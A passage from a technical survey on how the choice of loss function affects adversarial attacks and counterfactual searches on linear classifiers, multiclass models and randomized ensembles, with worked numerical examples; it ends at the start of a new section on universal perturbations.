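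The logistic penalty has no such setting. The extra confidence it produces depends on c. Once c is well above its threshold, each tenfold increase in c adds only a little under half a unit to t.

With a squared penalty, the input can cross the boundary only if the target is on the far side. If the target is a margin of −κ, the input reaches the boundary when c = m/(κ‖w‖²), which in the example is 0.8 for κ = 1 and 8 for κ = 0.1. The overshoot can't exceed κ/‖w‖, so a smaller κ keeps the result closer to the boundary but requires a larger c. A target of −1 gives the squared training loss for the wrong label, so that loss works as a penalty, even though maximising the squared loss for the true label can push the input the wrong way.

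### Counterfactual explanations

A rejected loan applicant may want to know what would have to change for the bank's model to approve the loan. A counterfactual explanation is a nearby input that gets the desired decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) noted in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* that attackers were already solving this problem, and called DeepFool's smallest change "a counterfactual by a different name".

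The same optimisation produces both counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples, but Freiesleben (2021), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, argues that they differ in their relation to the true label and in how close the altered input must be to the original. For example, an applicant who pays off a debt may really have become a better risk, in which case the model's new answer is correct and the altered input is not an adversarial example.

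Wachter and colleagues use a squared penalty. *Interpretable Credit Application Predictions With Counterfactual Explanations* (2018) applies it to loans, adjusting the weight until the model's output is within a set tolerance of the target. The tolerance is needed because, as shown above, no finite weight reaches the target exactly. But if the target is the boundary itself and the tolerance is 0.1 in the score, the search in the running example can stop at c ≈ 8 with a score of 0.1, still on the original side. An applicant who made the suggested change would be turned down again. Placing the target past the boundary by more than the tolerance prevents this.

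Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, compared this squared loss with DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack on linear models. They put the weight λ on the squared distance instead of the penalty. For a target score s′, their solution is

v = (s′ − s)/(λ + ‖w‖²) · w.

With s′ = 0 and λ = 1/c, this is the "target 0" column of the table. It matches DeepFool's step only in the limit as λ goes to zero. The paper describes raising λ until the score reaches the target, but λ has to be lowered because it multiplies the distance. Because of an algebra error that the published version corrects, the 2021 preprint by Pawelczyk and colleagues also gave a finite λ that supposedly reaches the target exactly. In the running example that λ is about 1.04, which gives t = 3.84.

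The paper's analysis of the Carlini-Wagner attack omits the cut-off at zero. It takes the solution to be a step of c times w towards the boundary, and concludes that this matches the squared-loss solution in the limit if c is exactly 0.8 in the running example. At c = 10, this formula would move the input 50 units, but the actual attack stops after 4. With the target on the boundary, the two solutions therefore agree in the limit for every c from 0.8 upwards. The paper's upper bound on the distance between them still holds, but for large c it is much looser than necessary.

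They also ran the methods on three datasets about income, bail and credit. For each input, they ranked the features by how much each method changed them, then computed the correlation between the rankings. On logistic regression, the squared loss had average correlations of 0.88 to 0.95 with the two attacks. These are lower than expected, because on a linear model all three changes should be parallel to w, which would give a correlation of 1.

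The optimiser is a more likely cause of the shortfall on the linear model than curvature, because a linear model has no curvature and the correlations were higher on neural networks in five of six comparisons. The squared-loss search used Adam, which rescales the step for each feature separately, so a search that stops early can end up off the line along w. The experiment broadly supports the theory, but it is too noisy to separate the effect of the loss from that of the search.

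The comparison used Euclidean distance. Wachter and colleagues' original method scales each feature by how much it varies in the data, and with that scaling the smallest change that reaches the boundary is generally not along w.

Other counterfactual searches use cross-entropy or the hinge loss, which *Explaining Black-Box Models through Counterfactuals* (2023) lists as conventional choices and computes from scores instead of probabilities. These searches minimise the loss for the desired class, so they avoid the flat region where an attacker who raises the loss for the current class gets stuck. With two classes, cross-entropy for the desired class is the logistic penalty in the table, and the hinge loss is max(0, 1 + m), the reverse hinge loss with a required confidence of 1. With the hinge loss, the search in the running example stops at t = 4.2 for every c of at least 0.84.

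*A Generalized-Bayes Perspective on Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) reports that a fixed weight is widely used, partly because an exact constraint may have no solution when the model is nonlinear. A fixed weight always gives an answer, but that answer may not cross the boundary. With the hinge loss and c = 1 in the running example, an applicant 10 units from the boundary would get a list of changes that covers only half the distance.

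## More than two classes: cross-entropy, the margin loss and one target at a time

With two classes, a single margin determines whether the classifier is right, so all losses that strictly decrease with the margin share the same best perturbation. With three classes, the best perturbation can depend on the loss, even for a linear classifier.

A linear classifier with K classes computes one score per class and picks the class with the highest. The true class then has K − 1 margins, one over each rival. Wang and Scott (2023), in *Unified Binary and Multiclass Margin-Based Classification*, prove that any loss that treats all classes alike and depends only on score differences is a symmetric function of these margins. Cross-entropy, for example, is

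log(1 + Σ exp(−mⱼ)),

where mⱼ is the true-class score minus the score of rival j. The classifier is wrong as soon as one rival overtakes the true class, so only the smallest margin matters for the attack. The margin loss, which is the highest rival score minus the true-class score, tracks exactly that. Cross-entropy adds up contributions from all the rivals.

### A three-class example

Take an input with one feature, which the attacker can change by any δ from −1 to 1. The true class always scores 0, and its two rivals score

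- A: −0.1 − 0.2δ
- B: −5.025 + 4.975δ

At δ = 0, rival A's score is just below the true class's, and the two are equal at δ = −0.5. Rival B's score is far below at δ = 0. The gap closes quickly as δ increases, but reaches zero only at δ ≈ 1.01, just outside the budget. The attack therefore succeeds only at the left end of the range. In the last two columns, the number after the semicolon is the slope with respect to δ.

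| δ | A | B | Classifier | Cross-entropy | Margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.1 | −10 | wrong | 0.74; −0.10 | 0.1; −0.2 |
| 0 | −0.1 | −5.03 | right | 0.65; −0.08 | −0.1; −0.2 |
| 0.5 | −0.2 | −2.54 | right | 0.64; 0.12 | −0.2; −0.2 |
| 1 | −0.3 | −0.05 | right | 0.99; 1.70 | −0.05; 4.975 |

An attacker who exactly maximises cross-entropy chooses δ = 1 and fails. The margin loss is highest at δ = −1, where the attack succeeds.

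Gradient ascent on cross-entropy can find an adversarial example when exact maximisation does not. At the original input, δ = 0, both cross-entropy and the margin loss increase as δ decreases, so sign steps of 0.25 take δ to −1 on either loss. The cross-entropy attack succeeds here only because the local search misses the global maximum. From δ = 0.5, a possible random restart, cross-entropy increases with δ, and the search ends at δ = 1, where the classifier is still correct. From the same starting point, sign steps on the margin loss reach δ = −1 in six steps.

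The slope changes sign at δ ≈ 0.33 for cross-entropy and at δ ≈ 0.95 for the margin loss. With small steps and a uniformly random start, the attack therefore succeeds 67% of the time with cross-entropy and 98% with the margin loss.

### Why cross-entropy can rank a failure above a success

At δ = 1, the rivals add 0.74 and 0.95 to the sum inside the logarithm. At δ = −1, A adds 1.11 and B adds almost nothing. The loss is therefore higher at δ = 1, where both rivals score just below the true class, than at δ = −1, where A scores above it and the attack succeeds.

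A rival class adds more than 1 to the sum exactly when it scores higher than the true class. So cross-entropy is at most log K when the classifier is right and at least log 2 when it is wrong. Between those values, the attacker can't tell from the loss alone whether the attack has worked. With two classes the limits coincide, but with three the ambiguous range runs from 0.69 to 1.10, which includes both ends of the example, and with a thousand it extends to 6.91. *Sequential Difference Maximization* (2025) gives a ten-class case in which an attack reaches a cross-entropy of 1.196 but fails, because the true class has a probability of 30% and the best rival only 20%. If two classes share nearly all the probability, an attack can succeed at a loss barely above 0.69.

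The three-class counterexample in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, which Robey and colleagues published earlier, works in a similar way. The classifier has two features and scores the classes −x₂, −x₁ and x₁. The first class is the true one, and the input is (0, −1). With a Euclidean budget of 0.8, cross-entropy is highest after a change of (0, 0.8), which gives scores of 0.2, 0 and 0. This change lowers the true class's score but raises neither rival's, so the attack fails. A change of (0.57, 0.57) succeeds because it raises the third class to 0.57 and leaves the true class at 0.43.

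Both counterexamples depend on the scale of the scores. If we double the weights in the two-feature example, the input that maximises cross-entropy fools the classifier. In the one-feature example, multiplying all the scores by 3 has the same effect. Larger scores make the biggest term dominate the sum, so cross-entropy ranks inputs more like the margin loss does. They also make saturation worse, so an attacker who scales up the scores to fix the ranking may get gradients too small to follow.

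### The multiclass hinge loss

Crammer and Singer (2001), in *On the Algorithmic Implementation of Multiclass Kernel-based Vector Machines*, generalised the margin to several classes so that they could train a multiclass SVM directly, where most earlier methods combined several two-class classifiers. The resulting hinge loss is

max(0, 1 + margin loss).

The hinge loss is zero and flat when every rival's score trails the true class's by more than 1, like its two-class version at margins above 1. Otherwise it equals the margin loss plus 1, so the two losses have the same gradient. In the one-feature example it works as well as the margin loss, but multiplying the scores by 20 makes it flat from δ = −0.25 to δ = 1, so gradient ascent doesn't move from either starting point.

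Another multiclass hinge loss, due to Weston and Watkins, sums max(0, 1 − mⱼ) over all the rivals. It is 1.65 at δ = 1 and 1.1 at δ = −1, so it puts the two endpoints in the same wrong order as cross-entropy does. The misranking therefore comes from summing over the rivals instead of taking the largest term, not from the logarithm or the exponentials.

*Hybrid Federated Learning for Multimodal Fusion under Missing Modalities and Site Heterogeneity* (2026) smooths Crammer and Singer's loss by replacing the maximum over its terms zⱼ with (1/τ) log Σⱼ exp(τzⱼ). With C classes, this raises the loss by at most (log C)/τ. Cross-entropy is the same smoothing applied to max(0, margin loss), with τ = 1. For three classes, it can therefore exceed max(0, margin loss) by as much as log 3 ≈ 1.1, while an attacker in the example has to distinguish values of 0.1 and 0.

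Adding a second term to cross-entropy also gives the margin loss. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) points out that the margin loss combines an untargeted cross-entropy attack, which lowers the log-probability of the true class, with a targeted one, which raises that of the leading rival. The logarithm of the sum over all classes appears in both terms with opposite signs, so it cancels and leaves a difference between two scores. The paper also lists the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which divides the margin loss by a second score difference, so adding a constant to every score leaves it unchanged.

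### When the margin loss fails

An attack that only lowers the probability of the true class can switch between competing classes as it runs. *Opportunistic Target Selection* (2026) calls this class drift and argues that the margin loss avoids it by always following the nearest competing class. But the attack may be unable to reach that class within the budget.

Suppose rival A now scores −0.3 − 0.2δ and rival B scores −5.025 + 5.125δ. A now stays below the true class across the whole range, while B exceeds it above δ ≈ 0.98. A is the higher-scoring rival at δ = 0 and δ = 0.5, so ascent on the margin loss from either start decreases δ and ends at δ = −1, where A is still 0.1 below the true class. Only starts above δ ≈ 0.89, or 6% of the range, lead to B. B affects the cross-entropy gradient at smaller δ, so ascent on cross-entropy succeeds from any start above δ ≈ 0.28, or 36% of the range.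 In this case cross-entropy is the better attack loss for gradient ascent, even though the margin loss still has the right global maximum.

The margin loss is a maximum of linear functions, so it is convex. With one feature, its graph is either a straight slope or a valley made of straight pieces. A valley has a local maximum at each end of the allowed range, and gradient ascent climbs whichever side it starts on.

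Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, illustrate this with a one-feature, three-class linear classifier. The loss is lowest at the original input and rises on both sides, but only the left end gives an error. A random start has a 50% chance of landing on the left side, so PGD with two restarts succeeds with probability 1 − 0.5² = 75%. In their second example, the side that leads to an error is so narrow that two restarts succeed only 25% of the time, or about 13% per start.

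They then measured how often this happens in a million random linear classifiers, again with one feature. The original input was 0, the budget was 1, and they drew the weights and constants uniformly between −1 and 1. They treated the class with the highest score at 0 as the true class. With three classes and two restarts, PGD found an adversarial example 96.16% of the time when one existed.

If both rivals could win within the budget, PGD always succeeded. It must, because either the rivals win at opposite ends, so both ends are errors, or they win at the same end, and the loss rises towards that end from every point. If only one rival could win, the success rate was 92.39%. The two rates imply that about half of the attackable inputs were of this kind. Gowal and colleagues found the same pattern with more classes, and they regard having few reachable rivals as the hallmark of a good classifier.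 The attack therefore tends to miss more adversarial examples on good classifiers, where an accurate test matters most.

Random weights on a single feature don't resemble a trained classifier, so these percentages don't estimate how often PGD fails in practice. With hundreds of features, restarts may help less than they do here, because random changes mostly cancel out and the same rival class is likely to lead at nearly every starting point.

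### One rival at a time

Gowal and colleagues' remedy, MultiTargeted, is to run PGD separately for each rival. Each run maximises one score difference, the rival's score minus the true-class score, no matter which rival is currently ahead. They prove that for a linear classifier this always finds an optimal attack, provided that there is at least one run per rival and that the set of allowed inputs is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The proof has three steps:

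1. Each score difference is a linear function of the perturbation. A linear function on a convex set has no local peak below its global maximum, so gradient ascent with suitable steps reaches the maximum from any start.
2. The margin loss is the largest of the score differences. The order of two maximisations doesn't matter, so the highest margin loss within the budget is the largest of the separate maxima.
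3. The attacker therefore only has to keep the best of the K − 1 results.

In the modified example, the run for A ends at δ = −1 and fails, while the run for B ends at δ = 1 and succeeds by a margin of 0.1.

The theorem defines an optimal attack as one that maximises the surrogate loss. It mentions both the margin loss and cross-entropy, but it is true only for the margin loss. In Robey and colleagues' two-feature example, cross-entropy is highest at a change of (0, 0.8), and neither of the two runs ends there. The attacker loses nothing by missing that change, since it doesn't fool the classifier.

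The second step does not need linearity. Robey and colleagues prove that for any classifier, an exact maximiser of the margin loss over all rivals and perturbations is an adversarial example if one exists. They note that, unlike Gowal and colleagues' theorem, theirs is not restricted to linear functions. However, their result assumes the maximum has been found, while Gowal and colleagues show when gradient ascent will find it. With a Gaussian kernel, a score difference can have several peaks, so even a separate run for each rival can stop at a lower one.

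The convexity of the allowed set also matters. Gowal and colleagues give an example with a non-convex set in which PGD on the margin loss is more likely than MultiTargeted to find the worst input, and another in which a slight shift of the input reverses the result. Limiting how many features the attacker may change makes the allowed set non-convex.

### The cost, and which rivals to try first

For a linear classifier with a norm budget ε, the attacker doesn't need PGD at all. The lowest margin over rival j is

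mⱼ − ε‖wⱼ − w‖*,

where w now stands for the weights of the true class and wⱼ for those of the rival. The attack can succeed if this is zero or less for at least one rival. That takes K − 1 short calculations, which is cheap even with a thousand classes.

On a curved classifier, every rival class needs its own search, which means 9 searches per image for handwritten digits and 999 for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Gowal and colleagues suggest saving time by targeting only the rivals with the highest scores. AutoAttack, a widely used set of attacks for testing neural networks, targets the top nine.

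The rival with the highest score does not always have the nearest boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues describe the inputs that a linear classifier assigns to one class as a convex polyhedron, a region with flat faces. The shortest way out of it is through the nearest face. The distance to the boundary with rival j is mⱼ/‖wⱼ − w‖. In the modified example, A trails by 0.3 and its boundary is 1.5 units away, while B trails by 5.025 but its boundary is 0.98 units away.

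Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, use this ratio to choose targets for attacks on neural networks. They compute it for the 100 highest-scoring rivals, with gradients in place of the weights, and run a targeted attack toward each of the best nine. Their printed lemma for the linear case omits the constants b and has its signs reversed, so following it literally would mean choosing the farthest rival and moving away from it. The method uses the full scores, and the text correctly describes the ratio as the gap divided by the speed at which it closes.

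### Disguising an input as a chosen class

Sometimes the attacker cares which wrong answer the classifier gives. *Evasion Attack of Multi-Class Linear Classifiers* (Xiao, Stibor and Eckert, 2012) gives the example of an email sorter with topics such as sports, politics and lifestyle. A spammer advertising medicines would rather have their email filed under lifestyle than politics.

A disguise is harder than a MultiTargeted attack because it has to raise the target's score above that of every other class. A MultiTargeted run only has to raise it above that of the true class, and if a third class ends up ahead of both, the classifier is still wrong. For an attacker who knows the weights, finding the disguise that changes the input least is a linear problem with K − 1 constraints, plus any limits on the features.

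Xiao and colleagues' attacker doesn't know the weights. As in Lowd and Meek's work on two-class filters, the attacker can only submit inputs and observe the predicted class. They start with one input, their own spam message, and have no examples from the other classes. Without scores they have no slope to follow, so they compare disguised versions of the message using a cost function, the same kind of weighted sum that Lowd and Meek use.

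The paper proves that the smallest weighted change that disguises an input as a given class puts it on the surface of that class's region. A second theorem states that, when changes to all features count equally, the smallest change that takes an input out of its current class alters a single feature. This agrees with the ℓ1 result for two classes, where the best attack puts the whole change on the feature with the largest weight. But the theorem requires the current class's region to lie strictly inside the limits on the features, which is impossible under the paper's assumptions. The paper assumes the weight vectors are linearly independent, so there are at least as many features as classes. The K − 1 comparisons with other classes then leave the region unbounded in some direction, so it always extends to a limit. The conclusion still holds whenever the single feature can change far enough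 within its limits.

The attack changes one feature at a time and uses binary search to find where the predicted class changes. For each class, it keeps the altered input that differs least from the original. It then repeats the search from each of these inputs, so later rounds can combine changes to several features.

Xiao and colleagues tested it on two linear classifiers, with at most 10,000 queries per attack:

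| | Newsgroup posts | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 7,505 posts | 210 images |
| Classes | 20 topics | 10 women |
| Features | 61,188 word counts | 100 principal components |
| Task | disguise a "for sale" post as another topic | disguise one woman as another |
| Average cost above the minimum | 79% | 51% |

They computed the minimum by solving the linear problem for each target class with the true weights. The percentages therefore measure the excess that results from the attacker not knowing the weights, averaged over all target classes. An attacker who only wants to leave the current class could do better or worse than this average. Part of the excess on the newsgroup posts probably comes from the query limit, since 10,000 queries are too few to test each of the 61,188 words even once.

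## One perturbation against several classifiers or many inputs

Every strictly decreasing loss has the same best perturbation against one two-class linear classifier. This no longer holds when a single perturbation has to fool several classifiers or work on many inputs. Each classifier or input then has its own margin, and a change that lowers one margin may raise another. Attackers usually add up the losses, and the shape of the loss determines which margins the search lowers.

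For linear classifiers with weights wᵢ, the gradient of the summed loss adds up the vectors y · wᵢ, each multiplied by the slope of the loss at that classifier's margin. The slopes therefore act as weights:

- The negative margin has the same slope everywhere, so every classifier counts equally, even after the attack has fooled it. Summing it amounts to attacking one classifier that averages all the scores.
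- The reverse hinge loss has a slope of 1 until the classifier is wrong and 0 afterwards, so the search works only on classifiers that are still right.
- The logistic loss is steepest at negative margins and almost flat at large positive ones, so the search works hardest on classifiers it has already fooled.

### Two pairs of classifiers

Suppose classifiers A and B both classify an input correctly with a margin of 1. The attacker can change one feature by any δ between −1.5 and 1.5, which gives A a margin of 1 + δ and B a margin of 1 − δ. Choosing δ = −1.5 fools A and δ = 1.5 fools B, but no single δ fools both.

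The summed reverse hinge loss is 2 for every δ from −1 to 1 and higher outside that range, so its minima are changes that fool neither classifier, apart from exact ties at the two ends. A search that starts at δ = 0 doesn't move, and one that starts at δ = 1.4, where B is already wrong, moves back towards 1. Squaring the loss is worse because the sum then has a single minimum at δ = 0. The averaged classifier's score is 1 for every δ.

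The summed logistic loss rises from 0.63 at δ = 0 to 1.05 at δ = ±1.5. Gradient ascent therefore ends at one of these two endpoints and fools one classifier, unless it starts at exactly 0, where the two gradients cancel.

The reverse hinge loss does better when one perturbation can fool both classifiers. Suppose the attacker changes two features by p and q, with a Euclidean budget of 1.5, and classifiers A and B have margins 1 − 4p and 1 − q. The change (0.25, 1) moves the input to both decision boundaries and has length 1.03, which is within the budget. Gradient descent on the summed reverse hinge loss first lowers mainly A's margin. Once A misclassifies the input, its term in the loss is zero, so descent lowers only B's margin until B misclassifies the input too.

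The summed logistic loss is highest at about (1.50, 0.11). A is wrong there by a margin of 5, while B is still right by 0.89. Attacking the averaged classifier gives (1.46, 0.36), where B is still right too.

Dividing A's score by 4 changes none of its predicted labels, but it changes these results. The attack on the averaged classifier now moves each feature by 1.06 and fools both classifiers. With the summed logistic loss, B still classifies the input correctly, by a margin of 0.23. The reverse hinge loss leads to a perturbation that fools both classifiers at either scale.

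### A game between learner and attacker

Perdomo and Singer treat the problem as a game in which the learner picks one classifier from a known set, possibly at random, and the attacker picks a perturbation without seeing that choice. The attacker wants a guarantee against the whole set, so it measures success by the highest accuracy that any classifier in the set keeps under the perturbation.

The attacker may need to randomise too. In the opposed pair above, any fixed perturbation leaves one classifier 100% accurate. If the attacker chooses δ = −1.5 or δ = 1.5 with equal probability, each classifier is right only half the time.

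Perdomo and Singer find the probabilities with multiplicative weights, a standard method for solving such games:

1. Give every classifier the same weight.
2. Find the perturbation that fools classifiers with the largest total weight. This is the attacker's best response.
3. Reduce the weight of each classifier that it fooled, so that the next round concentrates on the others.
4. Repeat, and then attack with a perturbation drawn at random from those found.

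The second step is the difficult one. For linear classifiers, Perdomo and Singer solve it exactly by dividing the input space into regions, one for each combination of classifier outputs. Each region is convex, so a quadratic program can find the point in it closest to the original input. The attacker then picks the most damaging region that can be reached within the perturbation budget. Five two-class classifiers give at most 32 regions, but 20 can give more than a million.

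A faster alternative is to run PGD on the weighted sum of reverse hinge losses. This sum is zero exactly when every classifier is wrong. For two-class linear classifiers it is also convex, so PGD can't get stuck in a suboptimal local minimum.

They prove that PGD gets within any chosen precision of the lowest possible sum. If one perturbation within the budget fools all the classifiers, the lowest sum is zero, and the best response also attains it. No such perturbation exists for the opposed pair, so the theorem guarantees only a sum close to 2.

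Even when a joint solution exists, the theorem bounds the summed loss, not the number of classifiers that are wrong. A sum of 0.01 can mean that every classifier is still right by a tiny margin. The attacker can avoid this by aiming for a margin of −κ, as Carlini and Wagner do, if the budget allows it. With n equally weighted classifiers, a precision finer than κ/n then guarantees that all of them are wrong.

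### Five support vector machines

Perdomo and Singer tested the attacks on linear SVMs trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They trained five SVMs to tell 0 from 1 and another five to tell apart 0, 1 and 2. For each SVM, they blanked out a random 75% of the pixels in the training images, so the SVMs in each set relied on largely different pixels. All had test accuracies above 97%. The attacks used 100 images that every SVM in the set classified correctly, and limited the Euclidean norm of the perturbation to 2.3 for two classes and 1.3 for three.

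The table gives the accuracy after each attack. "Highest" is the accuracy of the most accurate SVM on each image, averaged over the images, and "mean" is the average accuracy over all five SVMs.

| Attack | Two classes: highest | Two classes: mean | Three classes: highest | Three classes: mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best attack on a single SVM | 100% | 80% | 100% | 80% |
| Averaged classifier | 65% | 33.8% | 55% | 31.4% |
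| Reverse-hinge PGD, 30 rounds | 42% | 29.7% | 52% | 34.6% |
| Exact method, one perturbation | 34% | 12.8% | 30% | 12% |
| Exact method, 30 rounds | 15% | 13.6% | 16.8% | 13.4% |

An attack designed for one SVM fools only that SVM, which explains the accuracies of 80% and 100%. With three classes, the highest accuracy stayed at or above 99% even with a budget of 40. The attack on the averaged classifier needed a budget of 2.1 to match the 16.8% that the exact method reached with 1.3.

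Perdomo and Singer give two reasons why averaging does badly. First, an SVM that already misclassifies the input keeps contributing to the gradient and pulls the search in its own direction. Second, a few SVMs with very negative margins can make the average wrong while the others still classify the input correctly.

With two classes, the reverse hinge loss beat averaging by 42% to 65%. The comparison is not quite fair, since the reverse-hinge attack had 30 rounds and the averaging attack only one perturbation, but Perdomo and Singer report that the extra rounds helped little here. With three classes, the gap was only 3 points, and averaging did better on mean accuracy. Perdomo and Singer did not test a summed logistic loss.

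Reverse-hinge PGD also fell well short of the exact method. For a single perturbation, the highest accuracy is the share of images that at least one SVM still classifies correctly. The exact method's figure was 34%, so one perturbation could fool all five SVMs on the other 66% of images. Because PGD's figure was 42%, it must have missed, on some of those images, joint solutions that satisfy the theorem's condition.

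The number of steps is one possible reason. After T steps, the theorem guarantees a sum within ε/√T of the minimum if each weight vector has length 1. For the 40 steps in the experiment, this gap is 0.36, which is too large to guarantee that any SVM is wrong. However, Perdomo and Singer report that using more and smaller steps made a negligible difference.

The theorem doesn't apply with three classes, because the attack then passes the score difference through a sigmoid, which makes the loss non-convex.

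### Attacking a classifier that does not exist

Choosing a classifier at random is also a proposed defence. *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) trains a second neural network on adversarial examples made against the first, and picks one of the two at random for each input. It tests the defence with PGD adapted to the random choice, and finds that averaging the networks' scores is more efficient than averaging their losses. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) repeats a similar finding for attacks on several networks at once. A randomised ensemble never averages its members' scores, so the reason for averaging them in the attack is less obvious than it is against a committee that decides by the average score.

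Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, analysed PGD on the expected cross-entropy, which is the average of the classifiers' losses weighted by how often the defender picks each one. For two-class linear classifiers, the gradient is

−y Σ αᵢ λᵢ wᵢ,

where αᵢ is the probability of picking classifier i and λᵢ, between 0 and 1, is the steepness of its logistic loss at the current input. This is the direction for attacking a single linear classifier with weights Σ αᵢ λᵢ wᵢ. Each PGD step therefore attacks an auxiliary classifier that may not be in the ensemble, and the auxiliary classifier changes from step to step as the λᵢ change.

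They call an attack consistent if it always fools at least one classifier when all of them are right at first and some perturbation within the budget can fool one. They prove that PGD on the expected loss is inconsistent, using two classifiers with opposite weights and equal constants, like the opposed pair above. The attack starts at an input where both margins are equal, so the gradients cancel and the input never moves.

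That proof depends on an unlucky start, which a random restart would almost certainly avoid, but in other examples restarts don't help. Suppose classifiers A and B have margins 1 − p and 1 − q, and the Euclidean budget is 1.1. The attacker can fool A with (1.1, 0) or B with (0, 1.1). Gradient ascent on the summed logistic loss ends at (0.78, 0.78) from every start, where both classifiers are still correct with a margin of 0.22. The summed loss is 1.18 at that point and 1.06 at (1.1, 0), so an exact maximiser fails as well. The reverse hinge loss leads to the same point.

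As with three classes, the misranking depends on the scale of the scores. If both scores are multiplied by ten, the summed logistic loss is 0.21 at (0.78, 0.78) and 1.31 at (1.1, 0). An exact maximiser would then fool one classifier, but a search from the original input would still follow the diagonal.

### Attacking the classifiers in turn

Dbouk and Shanbhag's alternative is called ARC, for Attacking Randomized ensembles of Classifiers. Against two-class linear classifiers it works as follows:

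1. Sort the classifiers by how often the defender picks them, and start with no perturbation.
2. For the next classifier, compute its distance from the input and the most damaging direction.
3. Add enough of that direction to the current perturbation that, after rescaling to length ε, the result fools this classifier if it is within reach.
4. Compute the ensemble's accuracy on the new input, and keep the new perturbation unless accuracy has risen.
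5. Go back to step 2 until every classifier has had one turn.

ARC is consistent for these classifiers. If an allowed perturbation can fool any of them, ARC finds one when it reaches that classifier, and it never later accepts a perturbation that raises the ensemble's accuracy. ARC doesn't require choosing a loss, because it computes each direction from a single classifier, for which all strictly decreasing losses give the same direction, and uses the error rate to decide which perturbations to keep.

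For neural networks, ARC estimates the nearest boundary as DeepFool does and repeats the procedure in small steps. Dbouk and Shanbhag used it to re-test the 2020 ensemble defence on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. With one network design and a max-norm budget of 8/255, the ensemble's robust accuracy was 61.1% against PGD but 40.7% against ARC. A single network trained on attacked images (standard adversarial training) reached 45.7% against PGD. In all ten combinations of design and norm, the ensemble had higher robust accuracy than the single network against PGD and lower against ARC.

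Using ten random restarts instead of one random start did not make PGD more effective. The ensemble's robust accuracy was slightly higher, at 62.95% compared with 62.80%. Across restarts, PGD keeps the perturbation with the highest expected loss, which need not be the one that fools the ensemble most often. This suggests that the loss is the problem, although ARC also differs from PGD in how it searches.

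Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out when a defender can still gain by choosing at random between two classifiers of any kind. Let r₁ and r₂ be the classifiers' error rates under attack, and let P be the share of inputs on which the attacker can fool either classifier but not both with the same perturbation. Random choice beats the better classifier exactly when P > |r₁ − r₂|. The best mix then uses each classifier half the time and has an error rate under attack of (r₁ + r₂ − P)/2. For example, if the error rates are 50% and 60% and P is 30%, mixing lowers the error rate to 40%. The 2020 defence is unlikely to benefit, because the attacker can fool its second network on every input.

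### When a joint solution is hard to find

ARC can miss perturbations that fool several classifiers. In the last example, raising the budget from 1.1 to 1.45 makes a joint solution possible, since (1, 1) has length 1.41. ARC first moves to (1.45, 0), which fools A, and then to about (0.58, 1.33), which fools B but no longer fools A. All three summed losses lead to a joint solution here.

In *Lattice Climber Attack*, Gnecco Heredia, Negrevergne and Chevaleyre (2025) compared ARC with PGD on the expected loss for two linear classifiers, varying the angle between their weight vectors from 0 to 180 degrees. PGD did better when the classifiers were vulnerable to similar perturbations, and ARC did better otherwise.

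Their own attack, which they first described in *Adversarial attacks for mixtures of classifiers* (2023), uses the reverse hinge loss only to test whether a joint solution exists. The attacker keeps a pool of classifiers that the current perturbation fools. The attacker adds each remaining classifier to the pool in turn and runs PGD on the pool's average reverse hinge loss. If the loss reaches zero, the attacker keeps the classifier and the new perturbation. Otherwise the attacker drops that classifier and keeps the old perturbation.

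The table compares the attacks on the worked examples. Each attack starts from the original input unless noted, and each entry is the number of classifiers that the final perturbation fools.

| Attack | 1 + δ and 1 − δ, budget 1.5 | 1 − p and 1 − q, budget 1.1 | 1 − p and 1 − q, budget 1.45 | 1 − 4p and 1 − q, budget 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Negative margin (averaged classifier) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
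| Summed reverse hinge | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Summed logistic | 1 (0 from δ = 0) | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| ARC | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Lattice climber | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

If PGD finds every joint solution that exists, the lattice climber guarantees a pool of classifiers that the attacker cannot enlarge. With two classifiers, taking the more likely one first also makes the result optimal. With more than two, the order can matter. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues give an example with four classifiers in which one perturbation can fool the first three together, but an attacker who starts with the fourth can never build a pool larger than two.

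No efficient attack is likely to avoid this problem in every case. Perdomo and Singer's exact method runs in polynomial time if the number of classifiers is fixed, but they argue that the general problem is NP-hard. If so, an efficient solution would also give efficient solutions to a large family of problems for which none are known.

Their proof uses the subset sum problem, which asks whether some of a given set of numbers add up to exactly B. They build one classifier per number, each using a different feature, and let the learner pick each classifier with a probability equal to its number. The attacker can fool any subset of the classifiers by choosing the sign of each feature, so any perturbation with an error probability of exactly B gives a solution to the subset sum problem. But an attacker wants the highest error probability, which is easy to reach here by changing every feature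 in the harmful direction, so that all the classifiers are fooled. The proof therefore shows that hitting a specified loss is hard, but not that finding the best response is.

A more relevant argument, in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021), compares fooling as many linear classifiers as possible to training one linear classifier to make as few errors as possible, with the perturbation in the role of the weights. That training problem is known to be NP-hard. The paper's printed formula counts ties as errors, but every score in its example starts at zero, so every classifier would be wrong before any perturbation. The argument works if ties count as correct. For the attack itself, Gnecco Heredia and colleagues state that with equally likely linear classifiers, there are perturbation budgets for which it is NP-hard to decide whether any allowed perturbation achieves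 at least a given error rate.

Decision trees classify inputs through a series of threshold tests, so they don't provide a useful gradient. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) attacks several trees at once with an exponential-time search over their joint decision regions, and reports that no efficient method is known. The attack became less effective against each tree as the number of trees grew.

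### One perturbation for many inputs

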